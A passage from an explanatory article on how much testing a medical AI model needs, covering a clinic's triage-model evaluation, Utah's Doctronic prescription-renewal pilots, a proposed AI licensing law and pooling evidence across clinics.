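In the reworded messages, the model catches 46 of the 50 urgent cases in all 16 runs. It misses three of the other four only when the patient uses a drug's brand name. The clinic adds a list of brand names to the model's instructions, and the model now catches all three. This is weak evidence that the clinic has solved the problem, because it wrote the list with those messages in mind. It needs to test the model on new messages with other brand names.

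The model also needs to be tested again when its version or its settings change. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models work for longer raised their scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 12 percentage points but made almost no difference on HealthBench. Another test is also needed if the messages change, for example when the clinic takes over another practice with older patients.

Repeat tests take less work than the first one because the clinic can run the old and new versions on its labelled messages and review only the ones the two versions sort differently. It should set aside some messages that nobody has used to adjust the instructions. Because nurses still read every message, the clinic also collects about 20 new urgent messages a week, or another 300 in 15 weeks.

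### Pilots and proposals for licensing AI

Similarly, doctors treat patients under supervision before they practise alone. In an Associated Press article (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts say AI that prescribes drugs should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of testing and training.

Utah has gone furthest in testing this. In January 2026 it waived some of its laws so that an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle addictive drugs, News From The States reports.

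Utah requires evidence from supervised work. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may renew drugs in that class on its own, and about 10% of later renewals get a safety review. If doctors found no harmful mistakes in 250 renewals, they could rule out a rate above about 1.2%. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* instead describes a review of the first 250 patients, which would be much weaker evidence because it averages little more than one patient per drug.

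The later reviews are better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If the system makes the same mistake with ten patients, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65), but some patients may have taken the wrong drug by then.

The Utah Department of Commerce's undated progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes the pilot as still in its first phase, with a clinician approving every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This shows that the system is safe when a clinician checks it, but not that it would be safe alone. The cases where the system and clinicians disagreed are more informative, and Doctronic, in its analyses, rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most. The state's medical licensing board nevertheless strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026, according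 to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026).

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October, one of which lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the system as working without direct human oversight, but according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), doctors must still review every case. The pilot lasts one year and covers only mild to moderate acne.

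A model law from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would go much further. It would license companies to diagnose and treat patients with AI that needs no human supervision of individual cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Performance in practice is a better test than an exam, though a regulator would still have to decide what failure rate would meet that standard and how many cases would be needed to show it. But if the state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get its provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, so it could start treating patients before anyone independent had checked the system. Idaho and Iowa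 considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not pass them.

A model's success on hard cases is weaker evidence that it can handle easy ones than a doctor's success would be. Utah's permission for one narrow task at a time therefore suits a model better than a general licence would. A licence for a model also covers every copy of it, and the developer can replace the model with a new version that nobody has tested.

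### The cost of testing and the human alternative

Few clinics would go to this much trouble. At one minute per message, the two doctors would spend about 33 hours between them labelling the 1,000 messages. The clinic would also have to wait 15 weeks to receive 300 urgent messages, and in that time the nurses would miss 12 of them, ten of which the model would have caught.

Nurses aren't tested this way either. The clinic's nurses would fail the 1% pass mark, and the doctors in Microsoft's study got many diagnoses wrong. Someone who can't get an appointment may have to choose between an imperfect model and no help. Utah started its first pilot partly because provider shortages and high costs make it hard for some patients to renew prescriptions.

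A model should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, and this comparison can require far fewer test cases. An employer who knows that staff fail 5% of the time needs only 60 cases without a failure to show that a model does better. But someone has to measure the staff's failure rate on the same cases, and few employers have done so. Even if the failure rates are equal, the risks may differ, because different nurses miss different messages, while a model may miss the same kind in every clinic that uses it.

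The amount of testing should depend on what happens when the model is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability from agents that act alone than from those whose work a person reviews. A model that drafts appointment reminders for a receptionist to read may need only a few dozen test cases.

Clinics can also pool their evidence. Copies of a model with the same version, settings and instructions make much the same mistakes, so evidence about one copy applies to the others. A thousand similar clinics could collect the 300,000 urgent messages in 15 weeks, rather than the three centuries one clinic would need. Each clinic would then need only a small test of its own, to check that its patients write much like patients at the other clinics.
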